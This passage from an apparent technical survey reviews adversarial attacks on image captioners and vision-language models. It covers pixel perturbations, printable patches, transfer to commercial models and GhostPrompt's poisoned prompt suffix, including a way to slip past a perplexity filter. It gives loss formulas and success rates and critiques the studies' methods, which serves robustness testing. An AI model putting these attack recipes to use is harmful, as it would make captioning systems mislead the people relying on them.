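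Reproducing the captioning result therefore requires only the block-wise attack and the fixed instruction. Adding BERT-Attack would change what the experiment tests and make any broken characters harder to explain.

### Where changing the words helps

Words matter more when the text differs from picture to picture. For each such task, Yin and colleagues took 5,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong after the attack. The table gives their results for OFA. In VQAv2, the model answers questions about pictures. In SNLI-VE, it judges whether a sentence follows from a picture, and in the three RefCOCO collections, it finds the object that a phrase describes.

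| Task | Text only | Picture only | Full procedure | Sum of the separate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 10.22% | 54.05% | 78.82% | 64.27% |
| SNLI-VE | 10.51% | 29.19% | 41.78% | 39.70% |
| RefCOCO | 13.15% | 40.82% | 56.62% | 53.97% |
| RefCOCO+ | 4.66% | 46.44% | 58.14% | 51.10% |
| RefCOCOg | 19.23% | 54.63% | 73.30% | 73.86% |

The full procedure stops at the first success, so its rate includes examples for which changing the picture or the text alone was enough. The last column shows the highest combined rate the separate attacks could reach, which assumes that no example fell to both. On VQAv2, the full procedure exceeds this limit by about 14.5 percentage points. If the runs were otherwise comparable, OFA withstood each separate attack but not the combination on at least that share of the questions. On RefCOCOg, the full procedure stays just below the limit, so the separate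 attacks could account for all of its successes.

Text-only attacks are weak here largely because the texts are short. VQAv2 questions average 6.21 words and RefCOCO phrases average 3.57. Many of these words, such as "what", "is" and "the", have no useful synonyms. Changing one word also alters 16% of an average question and 28% of an average phrase, which makes it hard to preserve the meaning.

The original results for BERT-Attack illustrate the problem. Li, Ma and colleagues attacked text classifiers with inputs of very different lengths and measured similarity with the same sentence encoder as VLAttack:

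| Text | Average words | Share of words changed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 885 | 1.1% | 0.81 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 4.1% | 0.77 |
| AG news items | 43 | 15.4% | 0.63 |
| SNLI hypotheses | 8 | 12.4% | 0.40 |

Changing 12.4% of an eight-word sentence means changing about one word. That was enough to cut the classifier's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 7.4%, so short texts are not inherently hard to attack. But the altered sentences' average similarity to the originals was only 0.40, and VLAttack requires more than 0.95, so most would not have passed. The low text-only rates in VLAttack therefore reflect its strict limits on rewording as well as any robustness of the models.

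The percentages also overstate how many answers became wrong. Yin and colleagues showed people 650 random question-and-picture pairs with the answers ViLT gave after the full attack. At least two of three raters called 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong and 307 (47%) definitely correct. The automatic success rate for the same model and task was 78.05%. Some of the difference may come from careless ratings, but a changed answer can also be another correct one, such as "couch" instead of "sofa". Yin and colleagues did not run a similar check on captions.

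### Altered prompts in newer models

A captioner built on a language model can often take any instruction, so an attacker might target its prompt. Someone might copy a prompt from a website that shares or sells them, without knowing that an attacker has added text to it. For this situation, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, looked for a single piece of text that, when added to the end of a prompt, makes a model give the attacker's chosen reply whatever the picture shows.

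The difficulty is that text optimised on one picture tends to work only with that picture. GhostPrompt therefore changes the text and a training picture in opposite directions:

min over text of the average of [max over picture change of −log P(target reply | picture, prompt)]

The attacker adjusts the added text to make the target reply more likely. Every few steps, the attacker also adjusts the picture to make that reply less likely, which trains the text under harder conditions. In VLAttack the altered picture helps the attack, but here the attacker uses it only for training and pairs the finished text with unaltered pictures.

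Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change it in tiny steps as with pixels. Zeng and colleagues therefore give each position in the added text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They adjust these probabilities by gradient descent, then choose the most likely token at each position.

On COCO pictures, with "too late" as the target reply, the attack succeeded on 58% of attempts with MiniGPT-4, 55% with BLIP-2, 51% with InstructBLIP and 34% with LLaVA-1.5. The best competing method reached 42%, 37%, 36% and 30% respectively. "Too late" is a useful target because it is rarely the right answer to a question about a photograph. The rates for "Yes" are slightly higher, up to 64%, but without the rate for unaltered prompts it is unclear how many of those answers would have been "Yes" anyway.

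These rates are far above the 10.22% for text-only attacks on OFA, but the attacker also has much more freedom. VLAttack may replace one word with a near-synonym, while GhostPrompt adds a string of largely meaningless words, such as "Jerusalem fonts center image download help". The target in that example is "Yes", and the string also contains "Yes" and fragments like it, so the model may partly be copying from its prompt.

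A person reading the prompt would probably notice such a string, and software can detect it too. A filter that rejects improbable text reduced the success rate on MiniGPT-4 to about 13%. But when the attacker repeated the normal part of the prompt four times before the added text, the whole prompt looked more natural and the rate rose to about 46%. Zeng and colleagues also report that the attack remains limited on commercial models.

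GhostPrompt used templates from two question-answering collections rather than requests for a caption, so its success rates do not apply directly to captioning. A short target such as "too late" is also a much simpler output than a full, believable description of something else. If the operator gives the captioner a fixed instruction, as in OFA, an outsider cannot use the attack.

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, did include captioning. They attacked the picture and the prompt together to make models reply "I am sorry", and measured how similar the replies were to that phrase. For LLaVA captions of pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 3, the similarity was 0.420 without an attack and 0.896 when they changed both the picture and the prompt. It was 0.752 when they changed only the picture and 0.741 when they changed only the prompt,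 so each change alone produced about two thirds of the full increase.

This is only tentative evidence that the prompt matters as much as the picture. Fang and colleagues left the words unchanged and added small numerical changes to the prompt's embedding, which someone who can only type a prompt cannot do. Needing access to the embedding also conflicts with their description of the attack as black-box. The paper gives two different pixel budgets, 8/255 and 16/255, for what appears to be the same experiment.

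Some of the results are also strangely regular. On COCO, the new attack scores exactly 0.05 higher than one competing method on all four tasks with LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, and the other competing method scores exactly 0.03 lower every time. Separate measurements would not normally differ by such constant amounts. Until someone repeats the experiment, its figures are weak evidence about prompts in captioning.

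Rewording can also be a defence. *PDA* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to paraphrase the prompt, replacing words and short phrases with synonyms much as BERT-Attack does. The system aims to recover a correct answer when an attacker has altered the picture, and the paper's examples include COCO captions. Malik and colleagues tested modified captioning prompts for the same purpose, but warn that an attacker who knows about the new wording could adapt the attack to it.

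Rewording the prompt can help either the attacker or the defender, so a tester should vary the picture and the prompt separately. A simple design has four conditions, pairing the clean picture and the attacked picture each with the usual prompt and a reworded one. If captions become unrelated or contain � only with attacked pictures, the altered pixels are the cause. If captions also fail when only the prompt changes, the captioner is sensitive to wording, which a test with a single prompt would miss.

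## Other image attacks: chosen captions, few pixels and patches

VLAttack's block-wise attack requires the public pre-trained model, changes every pixel slightly and does not control the wording of the wrong caption. Other attacks can make the model produce a chosen sentence, use only the captions the model outputs, or change only a small square that someone could print and wear. The definition of success also differs between papers, so two attacks with the same success rate may produce quite different captions.

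### Forcing a complete caption

Show-and-Fool is Chen and colleagues' white-box attack on Show and Tell. It uses the objective given earlier, c × loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖², with pixel values between −1 and 1. To keep them in this range, the attacker adjusts a separate number w for each pixel value and computes the altered value as tanh(w + arctanh(I)). Outputs of tanh always stay in this range, so no value needs clipping.

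The loss uses logits, the raw scores that the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary before it converts them to probabilities. For a chosen caption, the loss is

loss = Σₜ max(−ε, bₜ − aₜ)

where aₜ is the logit of the target word at position t, bₜ is the highest logit of any other word there, and ε is a safety margin, usually 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the third word should be "teddy", which has a logit of 6, while "stop" has 9. This position then adds 3 to the loss. Once "teddy" leads by more than 1, its term stays at −1, and the optimiser concentrates on words that are not yet winning. At each position the decoder receives the earlier words of the target caption, not the words it would have chosen itself.

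If every target word has the highest logit, greedy search will produce the target caption. But the sum leaves out the end token, so the attacker relies on the decoder to stop by itself. Beam search may also return another sentence with a higher total probability. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee success, and a tester has to run the captioner on the altered picture and read the caption.

Chen and colleagues also tried the negative log probability of the target caption as the loss. On 1,000 COCO pictures, it produced the exact target caption for 95.4%, against 95.8% for the logit loss, and changed the pictures less (an average distance of 1.858 against 2.213). They still recommend logits, because the gradient of a probability vanishes when the probability is close to 0 or 1, and some defences push it there. This argument is weaker for the log probability, because the gradient of −log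 p with respect to the target word's logit is p − 1, which is close to −1 when the word is very unlikely. Either loss should work on an undefended captioner, unless the software rounds tiny probabilities to zero.

The attack takes 1,000 steps, or about 38 seconds per picture on the graphics card that Chen and colleagues used. They searched for the constant c in five rounds, so a full search could take about three minutes.

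### Forcing only some of the words

Sometimes a tester only needs certain words to appear, such as "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" in the caption of a cake. Show-and-Fool has a second loss for this. For each keyword, it computes the same margin at every position and keeps the lowest:

loss = Σⱼ minₜ max(−ε, bₜⱼ − aₜⱼ)

Here aₜⱼ is the logit of keyword j at position t, and bₜⱼ is the highest logit of any other word at that position. Because the attacker no longer has a complete target sentence to give the decoder, Chen and colleagues start with the caption of the clean picture and replace it every five steps with the caption of the current altered picture.

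Two keywords can also be likely at the same position. If "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second words, both have a low loss, but the caption can only begin "A dog" or "A cat". Chen and colleagues therefore add a gate. When one keyword already has the highest logit at a position, the gate gives the other keywords a very large loss there, so the attack tries to place them elsewhere. The new caption for the cake image was "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

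The success rates were 97.1% for one keyword, 97.5% for two and 96.0% for three. Three keywords needed a larger average distance than a complete caption (2.626 against 2.213), so targeting keywords instead of a complete caption did not always make the attack easier. Keyword success is also a weaker measure of how wrong the caption is, because a caption can contain "dog" and still describe the rest of the picture correctly.

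Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, fix words at particular positions and leave the others free. A target might be "a _ riding a _", with any words in the gaps. Its probability is the sum over all the ways to fill them:

P(fixed words | picture) = Σ P(complete caption | picture)

With an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words, two gaps already allow 100 million combinations. Xu and colleagues have two ways around this.

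Generalised expectation maximisation (GEM) first estimates how likely each word is in each gap, given the current picture. It keeps the three most likely words for each gap, so two gaps give nine combinations. It then changes the picture to make the fixed words more likely, averaging over these combinations, weighted by their probability. It repeats these two steps up to 50 times.

The alternative, a structural support vector machine with latent variables (latent SVM), fills each gap with the single best word. It then finds the highest-scoring competing caption, where a caption's score gets a bonus for each fixed position at which its word differs from the target's, and changes the picture until the target scores higher. This method compares two complete captions, unlike Show-and-Fool, which compares the target with other words at each position separately.

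Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures with five target captions each. The table gives their success rates for Show and Tell and for Show, Attend and Tell, a captioner that uses the picture again before generating each word. Nearly every target caption began with a fixed "a".

| Fixed words | Show, Attend and Tell: GEM | Show, Attend and Tell: latent SVM | Show and Tell: GEM | Show and Tell: latent SVM |
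|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 98.1% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| All but one | 91.5% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| All but two | 75.9% | 84.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| All but three | 56.0% | 75.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |
| One | 89.1% | 85.0% | 46.1% | 28.7% |

On Show, Attend and Tell, each free word made the attack harder. The fixed words must appear at exact positions, and the decoder can fill a free position with a word that makes the next fixed word unlikely. In "a _ riding a wave", it might fill the gap with "large", after which "riding" is very unlikely.

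Show and Tell was harder to control because it receives the picture only once, before the first word. The attacker's influence on a late word has to pass through all the earlier words, and the success rate fell towards the end of the caption.

These rates are far below the 95.8% that Chen and colleagues report for Show and Tell. When Xu and colleagues ran Show-and-Fool's published code, it succeeded on 65.9% of targets, against 71.3% for GEM and 50.0% for the latent SVM. But Xu and colleagues fixed c, the setting that balances success against visibility, while Chen and colleagues raised it until the attack worked. Xu and colleagues also set the margin ε to 10,000 instead of 1. With a margin that large, the loss keeps rewarding higher scores for words that already rank first, so the optimiser focuses less on the others. Success rates for chosen captions are therefore hard to interpret without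 these settings.

Xu and colleagues measure distances with pixel values from 0 to 1, so doubling their figures makes them comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

In a brief untargeted test, Xu and colleagues lowered the probability of the clean caption without choosing a replacement, and the resulting captions were ungrammatical. A chosen-caption attack succeeds only if the captioner writes the attacker's sentence, which is normally fluent, so these attacks are a poor way to measure how often a captioner produces garbled text.

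### Attacking the encoder alone

An attacker with access only to the encoder might try to change the caption by making the encoder recognise the wrong object. Chen and colleagues tested this on 800 pictures, using two standard attacks on the image classifier inside Show and Tell. Both attacks always made the classifier output the chosen label, but that label, or a broader term such as "food" for "broccoli", appeared in only 22.4% of the captions for one attack and 34.5% for the other.

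In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found much the same with patches, small altered squares that they placed on 1,000 pictures. A patch that made the classifier label a picture as a bus put "bus" into 40.4% of captions, and one for a bird put "bird" into 32.1%. The captions could still describe most of the original scene, as in "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass". The decoder evidently uses much more of the encoder's output than the part that determines the label.

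Lapid and Sipper instead change the features that the decoder receives. They attacked ViT-GPT2, which joins a Transformer image encoder to the language model GPT-2, using only the encoder. Their untargeted attack minimises

cos(f(x), f(x′)) + 0.1 × ‖x − x′‖

where f(x) and f(x′) are the encoder's features for the original and altered pictures. The last term discourages visible changes, and a per-pixel budget also applies. VLAttack compares features in every block of both its encoders, but this attack uses only the image encoder's output. As in VLAttack, an untargeted run needs a random start.

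In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses another picture as the target and minimises one minus the cosine similarity between its features and those of the altered picture. This controls the caption only indirectly. Lapid and Sipper report that the captioner often wrote the exact caption of the target picture, but they give no rate.

The displayed captions are fluent and clearly wrong. ViT-GPT2 described an altered copy of the painting *American Gothic* as "A table with a bunch of stuffed animals on top of it". The average CLIP scores, each from 1,000 pictures, are less tidy:

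| Budget per pixel value | Untargeted: before | Untargeted: after | Targeted: before | Targeted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.301 | 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.189 | 0.286 | 0.134 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 is about 13 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and 0.3 is about 77. Raising the budget did not steadily lower the score. Lapid and Sipper suggest that large changes look unnatural and make the captioner more cautious, but they don't test this. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a good search should find features at least as far from the original. But once a caption is unrelated to the picture, pushing the features further may not lower its score any more.

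Because the clean scores also vary between rows, the table is no guide to how damage grows with the budget.

Lapid and Sipper also removed pictures that ViT-GPT2 already described badly, so the results apply only to pictures that the captioner handles well.

### Searching with the captions alone

Without gradients, an attacker can try many altered pictures and keep those with the worst captions. AICAttack, by Li and colleagues, does this by changing a limited number of pixels. It starts from a captioner's attention maps, which show how much weight the decoder gives each part of the picture for each word. The attacker adds up the maps for all the words in the caption and selects heavily weighted pixels, 500 for Show, Attend and Tell and 1,000 for BLIP, a Transformer captioner.

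Differential evolution then chooses the new pixel values. It keeps a population of altered pictures and makes new ones by combining three of them:

new = A + 0.5 × (B − C)

If the red value of a pixel has changed by 20 in A, 40 in B and 10 in C, the new picture changes it by 20 + 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 35. The attacker keeps a new picture if its caption has a lower BLEU score than the previous best. Each value can change by up to 50 levels, about three times the VLAttack limit, but only at the selected pixels. Li and colleagues found little improvement after five rounds.

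They describe the attack as black-box, but it needs an attention map. If that map comes from the captioner under attack, the attacker is using internal information. A map from a different captioner would avoid this.

Using attention to choose the pixels added very little in the paper's own comparison. On COCO with Show, Attend and Tell, BLEU-1 fell by 0.127 with attention and by 0.125 with randomly chosen pixels. The gap was wider on Flickr8k, another collection of captioned photographs, where the drops were 0.114 and 0.101. Most of the effect seems to come from the search, or simply from large changes to 500 pixels. A test with random pixels and random values would separate these two explanations.

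Despite its name, the "word-based attack" used as a comparison in the paper changes pixels rather than words. It selects the most heavily weighted pixels for each word separately and combines the selections, so words such as "a" and "in" influence the choice as much as "cat". On COCO it lowered BLEU-1 by 0.117, slightly less than random selection did.

Li and colleagues also list a drop of only 0.119 for Show-and-Fool, even though that attack replaced whole captions in its original tests. They may have run it with unsuitable settings, so their ranking of the methods is weak evidence.

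Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Ask, Attend, Attack*, aim for a chosen meaning while seeing only the captions. The method has three stages:

1. The attacker makes random changes to the picture and collects nouns, verbs and adjectives from the resulting captions, favouring those that suit a chosen theme. The attacker then builds a target sentence from these words.
2. A separate image classifier produces a heat map of the regions most relevant to the target sentence. The attacker allows larger changes in those regions.
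3. Differential evolution alters the picture, keeping versions whose captions are closer to the target according to CLIP's text encoder.

With ViT-GPT2, the METEOR score between the caption and the target rose from 0.201 for clean pictures to 0.696 for attacked ones. An attack that matched encoder features, as Lapid and Sipper do, reached 0.414, or 0.433 when it also queried the captioner. Feature matching can miss the intended meaning because the captioner may describe a different part of the target picture.

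Much of the attack's advantage came from choosing an easy target sentence. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the sentence from the first stage with random words, METEOR fell to 0.398, below the scores of the feature-matching attacks. A tester who must use a particular sentence will probably get weaker results than the paper's main score.

The attacked captions scored 0.952 in CLIP text similarity to the target sentences, but captions of clean pictures already averaged 0.64, so the chance level is 0.64 rather than zero.

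In these results, the attack could also make large changes, averaging 25 levels per pixel value, while VLAttack allows a maximum of 16. With an average change of 15 levels, the METEOR score was 0.556. The attack took about 151 seconds per picture, compared with 29 for simple feature matching, and a hosted captioner might charge for the many queries or limit them.

### One patch for many pictures

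CaptionFool, a 2026 preprint by Parekh, describes a change that the attacker computes once and then adds to any picture. The attack targets BLIP, whose encoder divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Parekh reports 577 patches, but a picture of 384 by 384 pixels has only 576, so the extra one is probably a summary token that the encoder adds.

The attacker first finds the patches that receive the most attention in each sample picture, and selects the positions that appear most often among them. Gradient descent then adjusts the content of these patches to make a caption such as "a picture of a balloon" more likely across all the samples. The attacker puts the same content in the same positions in every new picture.

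Parekh built the patches from 20 photographs and tested them on 50 others from COCO. For eleven ordinary target words, the average success rate was 52% with three patches, 84% with five and 94% with seven. Across all the groups of target words, seven patches gave averages of 94% to 96%. With few patches, the rate varied considerably between words. With three, it was 80% for "bottle" and 10% for "wires".

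Fifty pictures is a small sample. If an attack works on 47 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 84% to 98%. Reusing the same 50 pictures for every target word does not make the sample more representative.

It is also unclear how much of each caption was wrong. Parekh claims control over arbitrary captions, but the tests vary one word in a fixed phrase, and the examples suggest that a caption counted as a success if it contained that word. One example, "A person on a motorcycle with a bottle", could be right about everything except the bottle, so the 94% does not measure how often captions were unrelated to the image.

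Seven patches cover only 1.2% of the picture, but unlike VLAttack, the attack does not tightly limit how much it changes each pixel inside them. The patches can look like squares of coloured noise, and a person would probably notice them. A variant that scatters the changed pixels needed far more of them. For "balloon", it succeeded on 76% of pictures when it changed 20% of the pixels and on 98% when it changed 27%.

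CaptionFool also requires white-box access to BLIP, and Parekh tested no other captioner. CaptionFool shows that one reusable change can control a word in BLIP's captions, but not that an outsider could do this to a captioner whose parameters are private.

### Patches in a physical scene

A patch on a person's jacket faces further difficulties. The attacker doesn't know where it will appear in the picture, and printing, lighting and camera angle all change its colours and shape. Zhang and colleagues designed CAPatch for this setting, with a home surveillance camera as their main example. Their patch minimises

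L = L_caption + αL_detection + βL_attention + γL_smoothness

where α, β and γ set the weights of the last three terms.

The caption loss is nearly the same as the logit loss in Show-and-Fool. The detection loss is for captioners that use an object detector to draw boxes around interesting regions and pass only those regions to the decoder. It encourages the detector to draw more boxes that contain the patch. The attention loss makes the decoder give the patch more weight when it writes nouns, verbs and other content words. Zhang and colleagues limit this term because too much attention produced the caption "A bird is flying over a bird".

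The smoothness loss removes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a printer or camera would blur. During training, the attacker also moves, resizes and rotates the patch at random and varies its brightness and contrast, so that the patch doesn't depend on one exact view.

Zhang and colleagues count two kinds of success. A "caption makeover" replaces the description with an irrelevant one, such as a description of a bird over water. "Keyword hiding" removes words such as "man" and "person", though the rest of the caption may still fit the picture. In simulations, patches of 150 by 150 pixels covered about 6% of each picture. The average success rate across six target captions and three captioners was 80.1% for makeovers and 86.0% for hiding.

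The captioner with an object detector was the hardest to fool, with an average makeover rate of 65%, against 85% and 90% for the other two. Patch size mattered even more than the choice of captioner. For the bird caption, depending on the captioner, makeovers succeeded on 16% to 51% of pictures with a 100-by-100-pixel patch and on 89% to 99% with a 200-by-200-pixel patch.

A patch of random noise never caused a makeover and hid the keywords in only 3% to 4% of pictures, so covering part of the scene does not explain the results. When volunteers wore printed patches that filled about 5% of the picture, the rates were 73.1% for makeovers and 92.4% for hiding.

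All three captioners use recurrent decoders from before 2019. The physical tests show that an attack can survive printing and photography, but the rates may differ for newer systems.

### Choosing a test

The choice of attack depends first on what the tester can access and which failure matters. To look for replacement characters, the tester needs a captioner whose tokens can be byte sequences, such as ViT-GPT2. BLIP is unsuitable because its word pieces are made of whole characters. An untargeted attack works best for this because a targeted attack steers the decoder towards normal text.

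Whatever the attack, the tester should also run random changes of the same size and place. The table lists the main options.

| Purpose | Attack | What the tester needs | What changes | Caption to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find any serious failure | Block-wise attack from VLAttack | Public pre-trained model | All pixels, within a small budget | Usually unrelated, sometimes with � |
| Test a captioner with a known encoder | Lapid and Sipper | Image encoder | All pixels, within a budget | Often fluent and unrelated |
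| Force an exact sentence | Chen and colleagues | Whole model | All pixels, with a distance penalty | The chosen caption |
| Force words anywhere | Chen and colleagues, keyword loss | Whole model | All pixels, with a distance penalty | Contains the keywords, may be partly right |
| Force words at set positions | Xu and colleagues | Whole model | All pixels, with a distance penalty | Fixed words with free words between them |
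| Change the caption through few pixels | Li and colleagues | Captions, reference captions and an attention map | 500 or 1,000 pixels | Often only slightly different |
| Steer the meaning without model access | Zeng and colleagues | Captions and a separate image classifier | Many pixels, with a large average change | Close to a target chosen to be easy |
| Reuse one change on many pictures | Parekh | Whole model and sample pictures | Up to seven visible patches | Contains the target word, may be partly right |
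| Test a camera in a real scene | Zhang and colleagues | Whole model, or a substitute for training | A printed patch | Irrelevant, or missing the person |

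## Whether an attack image works on another model

An attacker rarely has the parameters of a captioner that a company runs as a service, so they often have to design the attack image on another model, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. If transfer is rare, the danger is mostly limited to captioners with public parameters, but if it is common, anyone with a public model can make a commercial service produce false captions without first sending it suspicious test pictures.

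Transfer depends on how much the two models have in common. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), for an attack to transfer, the perturbation must disturb the hidden model's encoder, and the disturbed features must then change the text.

A captioner fine-tuned from the surrogate should meet both conditions most easily, because fine-tuning starts from the surrogate's parameters. VLAttack relies on this, and it cut OFA's CIDEr score to 1.5% of its value on clean images. If two models share only an encoder, the first condition holds, but a different decoder may respond differently to the same features. An unrelated model may fail one or both conditions.

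### Early tests on captioners

Chen and colleagues made attack images using Show and Tell and tested them on Show, Attend and Tell. Both captioners used the image network Inception-v3, fine-tuned separately. At the strongest setting, BLEU-1 between the second captioner's output and the target caption was 0.534. BLEU-1 for such short captions mostly lies between about a third and two thirds, so the second captioner reproduced much of the target. But the attack images' average distance from the originals was 21.8, or about five levels per pixel value, which is roughly ten times the distance needed to attack Show and Tell itself.

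A third captioner, NeuralTalk2, was harder to fool. Even at a distance of 38.0, its captions from before and after the attack had a BLEU-4 score of 0.440 against each other. The other two captioners' captions for clean pictures scored only 0.352 against each other, so many of NeuralTalk2's captions probably changed very little, although Chen and colleagues describe it as fooled.

Exact sentences almost never transfer. When Xu and colleagues tested three captioners, an attack image made for one model produced the target caption on another in 0% to 2.3% of cases. This is consistent with the Show-and-Fool result, because two captioners often describe the same content in different words.

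Lapid and Sipper gave their attack images to a copy of ViT-GPT2 hosted by the company Hugging Face and got the same captions as on their own computer. They do not state how many images they tried. The test shows that the attack can still work after a hosting service processes the images, but not that it works on a different model.

In *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to produce untargeted perturbations of up to 16 levels, using Show, Attend and Tell as the surrogate. They then tested the perturbations on captioners that resembled the surrogate to different degrees. CIDEr scores fell by 54% on the surrogate, by 48% to 53% on captioners of the same design trained on different photographs, and by 33% to 43% on five captioners of other designs. Random noise of the same size lowered the score by only 1.5% on one of those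 five, so the drop came from the pattern of the perturbation.

The size of the perturbation mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On the captioner of the same design trained on COCO, CIDEr fell by 9% with perturbations of up to 8 levels, 48% with up to 16 and 90% with up to 32. Wu and colleagues also fooled a commercial Tencent service into describing a puppy on grass as a man on a woodland path, but they show only this one example.

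### Attacking the encoder of a current model

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested how much an attacker can achieve by controlling the encoder. They attacked four open vision-language models, computing gradients only through each model's own encoder. Their untargeted and targeted attacks took 50 steps each and work much like those of Lapid and Sipper.

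The researchers used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with a random target picture. After the attack, the model described the altered picture in one sentence, and a small language model judged the result. The table gives averages over four runs. The budgets of 0.05 and 0.20 correspond to about 13 and 51 levels.

| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
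|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The untargeted rates are very high even for FastVLM, whose encoder is a tiny part of the model. But the judge counted a success whenever the two sentences described "a different main idea, object, or action". A change from "a man surfing" to "a man standing on a beach" would count, though the new caption is still partly right, so the rates are probably upper limits on the share of unrelated captions. Zini and colleagues also give no rate for random noise, or for two differently worded captions of the same clean picture.

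Targeted attacks succeeded much less often, and on Phi-3.5-Vision a larger budget did not help. The researchers call this model highly robust to targeted attacks, but 50 steps may not have brought its features close enough to the target. They do not report the final distance between the features, which would show whether the attack failed in the encoder or later in the model.

They argue that the attack is a practical risk because an attacker can make images on a public model and use them against any system with the same encoder. They did not test this transfer and leave it to future work. A simple first test would be to give the attack images made on Qwen to its 72-billion-parameter version, which they say has the same encoder.

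### Why different encoders resist

Zhang, Bai and colleagues argue that earlier encoder attacks transfer poorly because different models rely on different parts of the picture. They took the 20% of patches most important to each model and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. For LLaVA and the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, the result was 0.112. Two random choices of 20% would give about 0.111 (4% of all patches in both sets, 36% in at least one), so the two sets agree no better than chance. But such measures of patch importance are only a rough guide to what a model uses.

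Agreement with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when the researchers looked for patches that matched a written description of the picture. Hiding these patches removed more of the caption's important words than hiding random patches. An existing attack, VT-Attack, reached only about 41% of the most relevant patches.

Their own attack therefore gets a description from a captioner, finds the patches that match it, and uses more of the budget there. Suppose the average budget is 8 levels, and the attacker spreads half of it evenly and the rest in proportion to relevance. Every pixel gets 4 levels, and a pixel with three times the average relevance gets another 12, for a total of 16. Because the budget limits the average rather than each pixel, the same budget allows larger local changes than in VLAttack.

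Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that their attack transfers better than earlier encoder attacks to both open and commercial models. But they count any output that differs from the correct one as a successful transfer, so harmless rewording can count as success, as it can in VLAttack.

### DarkLLM

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker describe the desired error in words, for example that a model should see a pair of stuffed bears. A small language model turns the description into a list of numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into a perturbation. Neither network uses the picture, so the attacker can add the same perturbation to any picture.

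For untargeted attacks, the researchers trained the system on 16 CLIP encoders and tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 12/255. They report a success rate of 19.3% on COCO captions and 19.0% on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. The 19.3% is easy to mistake for a share of captions, but it is the relative fall in CIDEr:

success rate = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score

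A clean score of 120, for example, would fall to about 97, which does not show how many captions became unrelated.

The older X-Transfer attack reached 21.0% on COCO and 18.5% on Flickr30k, so the claim that DarkLLM slightly surpasses it on captioning holds only for Flickr30k. Both are weak compared with the white-box attack by Malik and colleagues, which lowered LLaVA's CIDEr by 84% with a budget of only 2/255. Using one perturbation for all pictures and lacking access to the model each account for some of that gap.

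The targeted results look much stronger. Sun and colleagues used about 100 pictures and a budget of 16/255. Each model described the attacked picture and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The larger version of DarkLLM had a success rate of 67.7% on GPT-4o, 64.6% on GPT-4.1, 63.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 58.6% on GPT-5-mini.

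The threshold for success is low. The rater's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "Related but not highly similar". On GPT-4o, the average score over all pictures was 0.28, which is below the threshold. Successful attempts averaged at most about 0.41, and that assumes every failed attempt scored zero. A typical success therefore matched the target's general theme but not its description.

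Chance does not explain the results, though. AttackVLM, an older method, succeeded on at most 4% of pictures in the same test, so unrelated descriptions rarely exceed 0.3.

### M-Attack and its successors

M-Attack, from 2025, computes a separate perturbation for each picture. The perturbation moves the picture's features closer to those of a target picture in several CLIP encoders at once, so that it depends less on any one encoder's peculiarities. When Sun and colleagues ran M-Attack on GPT-4o, it succeeded on 43% of pictures with one encoder as the surrogate, 65% with a larger one and 86% with both.

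*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tests M-Attack with much stricter thresholds and introduces a successor, PRAF-Attack. The table's first column of rates comes from Sun and colleagues, and the others come from this newer paper.

| Model | M-Attack, threshold 0.3 | M-Attack, threshold 0.8 | M-Attack, threshold 0.9 | PRAF-Attack, threshold 0.8 |
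|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 22.4% | 6.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 2.1% | 0.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 77% (Flash) | 7.7% | 1.2% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | not tested | 5.7% | 0.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | not tested | 9.3% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | not tested | 13.2% | 2.0% | 30.7% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 86%, 22% or 6%, depending on the similarity threshold for success. The papers used different surrogate models, but their average similarities for GPT-4o are close (0.47 and 0.54), so the threshold probably explains most of the difference. Average similarity is better than success rate for comparing papers, provided they use similar raters.

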